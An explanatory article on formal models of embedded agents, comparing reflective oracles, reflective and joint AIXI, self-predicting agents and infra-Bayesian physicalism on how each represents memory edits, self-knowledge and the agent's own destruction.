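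Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, argue that bridge rules undermine the preference for simple hypotheses, because the physical laws may be simple but the bridge rules are probably longer. One reply is that the added length causes an AIXI-like predictor only a limited number of mistakes. After about a thousand bits' worth, it predicts as well as any rival with a thousand-bit description. Kosoy and Appel respond that practical learners can do far worse. If an agent earns a reward only for entering the right password, each extra binary digit doubles the number of passwords it may have to try, from about a thousand with ten digits to about a million with twenty.

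In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives an example of a mistake a dualistic agent can make because it describes the world from its camera's point of view. Someone throws a towel over the camera, and every pixel turns black. A black image is simple to describe, so the hypothesis "the laws of physics change when all the pixels are black" takes only a few more bits than "the laws of physics stay the same", and the agent gives it too much weight. In physical terms, the hypothesis is very complicated, since it makes a universal law depend on one particular camera.

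Kosoy and Appel add that a dualistic agent can't reason about its own origins, since its model presupposes that the agent exists. The theory of evolution explains why people exist, which is evidence for the theory, and it also predicts that overusing antibiotics will make bacteria resistant. For AIXI, treating its own existence as evidence for a theory would be meaningless.

Even if someone solves the translation problem, AIXI's hypotheses still exclude every world that runs AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers. A program can keep improving its lower estimates of AIXI's prior probabilities, but to choose an action, AIXI must determine which of two values is larger. If the values are very close, the estimates may never show which is larger.

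Adding AIXI to the list of possible worlds may force further additions. Meulemans and colleagues describe this problem for two agents that try to learn about each other. If the first agent adds the second agent's policy to its hypotheses, its own best policy may change. The second agent must then add the new policy, which may change its best policy, and so on. The process stops only if the set of hypotheses contains the agents that are best given that same set. An agent's beliefs have a *grain of truth* if they give the truth some positive weight. MIRI notes that an agent without one can still predict nearly as well as any program on its list, but its beliefs may oscillate forever and it may be wrong about hidden causes.

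### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an *oracle* is a source of answers that a program may consult, including answers that no program could compute. Normally an oracle can't answer every question about programs that consult it, so theorists need a second oracle for those programs, a third for programs that consult the second, and so on. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to avoid this series. Their *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "does program $T$ output 1 with probability greater than $q$?", where $T$ may consult the same oracle.

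A reflective oracle can handle a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the threshold in the query. Suppose $T$ queries the oracle on whether $T$ outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because $T$ would never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong because $T$ would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, $T$ outputs 1 half the time. The probability is then exactly ½, so the random answer is allowed.

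*Reflective AIXI* considers every world that a program with a reflective oracle can produce, including worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, which means that a program can make guesses at each answer that eventually converge, although nobody can tell when the guesses are close enough. Wyeth and Hutter consider the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, because limit computability gives reflective AIXI an approximation that improves the longer it runs.

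Unlike ordinary AIXI, reflective AIXI can represent a successor that is a slightly altered version of itself, such as a delivery vehicle's controller after radiation has changed it. Reflective AIXI can represent its own destruction as a world in which its commands stop having any effect.

But Meulemans and colleagues still class it as a decoupled agent, because its own policy is not part of the worlds it considers. It can represent a forged memory in another copy of itself, but when it plans, it takes its own record as true. It also has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter regard as a serious limitation because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat a chance to improve itself.

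### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter tried a more direct change. Other researchers had assumed, without proof, that it would fail. *Joint AIXI* applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as though one program had produced all of it. To plan, the agent uses the probability of each percept given all earlier actions and percepts, including the agent's latest action.

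Their first result is that joint AIXI's prior can fail to learn a very simple world, in which each percept copies the last action. Someone who saw the alternating actions and percepts "1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1" would soon guess the rule. But for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint prior gives to the correct next percept keeps falling below a fixed level less than 1, so its probability for the whole series of correct percepts tends to zero. AIXI's own prior avoids this because it includes the copying world with a weight that doesn't depend on the actions. In the joint prior, programs that predicted the actions gain weight whether or not they predict the percepts well.

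The troublesome sequence is uncomputable. Joint AIXI is also uncomputable, so it could conceivably produce such a sequence, but Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would. In their proof, an adversary chooses the actions that joint AIXI would normally choose itself.

The second result is that if one scales up the prior's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1, the predictions become correct in the long run in any deterministic computable world, whatever the actions are, provided that the percepts never stop. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to worlds with chance events, but the problem is open.

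The repair makes destruction harder to represent, because scaling the probabilities removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death. Without the repair, joint AIXI still counts only part of the risk. The joint sequence can end where a percept should come or where an action should come, but when joint AIXI plans, it replaces the predicted action with the one it chooses, and so assumes that it will always get to act.

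Suppose a planner of this kind knows the cave exactly. The robot earns 0.4 a step, the discount factor is 0.9, and there is a 0.2 chance per step that the roof collapses and destroys it. If any collapse comes before the robot's next action, the robot's future is worth $0.4/(1-0.72) \approx 1.43$, but the planner values it at 4, the same as in a cave with no danger. If the collapse comes after the action but before the percept, the planner accounts for the risk.

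### An agent that predicts its own actions

Meulemans and colleagues also put actions and percepts into one sequence, but choose the hypotheses so that the true world is among them. They define a *universe* $\lambda$ as a single probability rule for the agent's actions and percepts. The agent gives each universe a prior weight and updates these weights after every percept and every action. It therefore has a *self-model*, which predicts its next action, as well as a model of its surroundings.

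This makes the agent's own behaviour evidence about interference. Suppose a robot believes there is a 1% chance that it has a loose wire. It would make a certain wrong turn 1% of the time with sound wiring and half the time with a loose wire. After it makes that turn once, the probability of a loose wire rises to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 34\%,$$

and after a second wrong turn in a row it rises to 96%.

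If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions converge to the truth with probability 1, even if the world keeps changing. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to universes to satisfy this condition for a prior that includes all computable universes. They also construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, and prove that it exists. This predictor can reason about universes whose agents use that same predictor.

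The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, treating each possible action as evidence about the universe, as evidential decision theory prescribes. Meulemans and colleagues chose this method partly because it supports cooperation. Suppose two robots each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner gets 0. One robot thinks the other runs the same program with probability $p$. If the other runs a different program, it cooperates half the time. The first robot's expected reward is then $1.5 + 1.5p$ for cooperating and $3 - 2p$ for defecting, so an evidential reasoner should cooperate if $p$ is above about 43%, while a causal reasoner would always defect.

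The same method can mislead an agent about its own faults. Suppose the robot with the possible loose wire could earn a bonus of 0.1 by deliberately making the unusual turn. Its remaining work is worth 1 if the wiring is sound and 0 if it isn't. The turn can't loosen the wire, but making it would be evidence that the wire is loose, raising the probability to 34%. An evidential planner that used this self-model would value the turn at about 0.76 and the ordinary route at about 0.99, so it would give up the bonus, while a causal planner would make the turn.

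Rewriting the agent's program causes a different problem. A universe can predict that after some event the agent will always open the left door, whatever it has seen. But when the agent looks for its best policy, it replaces the self-model's predictions with the policy it is evaluating. In the warehouse example, it would value reading the label at 0.9, although the rewrite makes reading worth only 0.45. Meulemans and colleagues also define variants that plan only a limited number of steps ahead. If such a planner optimised only the present action and used its self-model to predict later ones, it would value reading at 0.45 and correctly choose to sweep, which is worth 0.75.

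Destruction is easier to handle than an edited memory, because a world model can represent it by predicting the same percept forever, whatever the agent does. An edited memory is harder because the model doesn't distinguish what happened from what the agent remembers. The self-model may show that a recorded action was unlikely, but the agent still treats the record as the true sequence of events when it updates.

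### Searching the universe for one's own program

Kosoy and Appel use hypotheses that describe the universe from outside rather than from the agent's point of view. Each hypothesis combines beliefs about the universe's physical state with beliefs about the outputs of programs. The agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothesis for places where the universe runs that code. If the universe runs it on a certain history, the agent should expect to find itself with that history.

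Making this precise requires a test of whether a universe runs a program. The test is whether the physical world would be different if the program's output were different. Suppose an agent wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines that its code, given the history "red room", outputs "raise the left arm", and then imagines that it outputs "raise the right arm" instead. If the physical world differs between the two cases, some body is acting on that output, so the hypothesis predicts the red room. If the world is the same, the agent has no reason to think the program is running there. A mathematical operation called the *bridge transform* carries out this comparison for all programs and replaces separate bridge rules.

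The comparison requires real uncertainty about what a program will output, because nobody can usefully imagine a world where 2 + 2 equals 5. With ordinary probabilities, the test's result is that nearly every program is always running. Kosoy and Appel therefore use *infra-Bayesianism*, in which a belief is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent chooses its policy in advance to minimise the expected loss under the worst distribution in the set.

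These world models can represent edited memories, because a universe can run the agent's code on any history, true or false. At first, this made learning impossible, because an agent that might have any memories at all could never rely on them. Kosoy explained her solution to Filan: the agent takes responsibility only for what it does after a *continuous* history. A history is continuous if the universe has also run the agent on every earlier part of it and the recorded actions are ones the agent would take. The agent treats anything it does after other histories as an external event outside its control.

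This condition is stricter than the consistency test that Orseau and Ring applied to memories. The greenhouse history with a false reading and a matching false action passes that test, but it isn't continuous, because nobody ever ran the controller on the false reading. Their environment that keeps deleting recent memories and changing the last observation, however, appears to satisfy Kosoy's condition. That environment runs the agent on each false observation and lets the agent continue from there, so it has run the agent on every earlier part of the resulting history. The physicalist agent would treat the original and altered histories as two branches of its life and choose well for both. The condition determines how the agent plans, but it doesn't let the agent tell from inside whether its own history is continuous.

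An agent of this kind can also represent its own destruction, as a universe that stops running its code, but the mathematics restricts how it can value that outcome. The bridge transform can show that a program is running but can't rule it out, since a finer description of the universe might always reveal it. An agent that prepares for the worst case therefore can't usefully prefer that a program not run. This leads to the *monotonicity principle*, which says that running more programs can never make things worse. Under this principle, an agent that cares only about its own experiences must treat death as the worst possible outcome.

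The designers of the cave robot could assign any value to its destruction, but the designers of this kind of agent can't rank its destruction above any other outcome. People can easily imagine fates worse than death, so the principle conflicts with ordinary human values. In a review about a year later, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

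The theory defines a policy, but Kosoy and Appel haven't proved how well it performs. Kosoy expects some simple guarantees. For example, if the agent can find out which universe it is in by running an experiment that loses it nothing, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. The policy can also be as uncomputable as AIXI's, depending on the prior.

| Model | Can it represent an edit to the agent's own memory? | Can it represent the agent's destruction? | What does it provide? |
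|---|---|---|---|
| Space-time embedding | Yes | Yes, if the utility defines what counts as the agent | A ranking of initial programs |
| Reflective AIXI | No, only an edit to another copy | Yes, as a loss of control | A policy that a program can approximate |
| Joint AIXI | No | Partly | A policy, with guaranteed learning only for the scaled version in deterministic worlds |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | No | Yes, as percepts that no action can change | A policy based on predictions that converge to the truth |
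| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Yes | Yes, but not as better than any other outcome for a selfish agent | A policy without proven performance |

### Whether there is a single right answer

These models differ so much that the problem may not have a unique solution. MIRI questions whether an agent should keep self-knowledge, a theory of the universe and a bridge between them as separate parts, and notes that babies don't seem to learn this way. MIRI also suggests that it may be strange for an agent to describe every possible world as if from outside, since no agent ever sees the world from there.

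The definition of a reflective oracle is precise, but it can allow several answers to the same question. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. Always answering yes, always answering no, and giving each answer with probability ½ all satisfy the definition, and no observation made beforehand could show which is correct. Two agents that rely on the same oracle will agree with each other, but someone must first choose which oracle they use.

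Other choices affect how an agent treats its own hardware. A computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against cosmic rays. Kosoy asks whether it then runs one copy of an AI or two, and whether the answer changes if the two calculations take place in separate rooms. Her theory avoids the question by counting only whether the universe runs the program on a given history, not how often. An agent using this theory would see no loss in shutting down one of two machines with identical histories, except the risk that the other might fail. An agent that valued each copy separately would count the shutdown as a death, even if the two agents agreed about every physical fact.

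Kosoy suspects there is nevertheless a best answer. She conjectures that all sufficiently advanced minds converge on a certain type, and infra-Bayesian physicalism is her best guess at that type. Nobody has proved that they converge. Even if they do, they might form beliefs the same way but differ in how much they value a second copy, because two agents can make the same predictions and still want different things.
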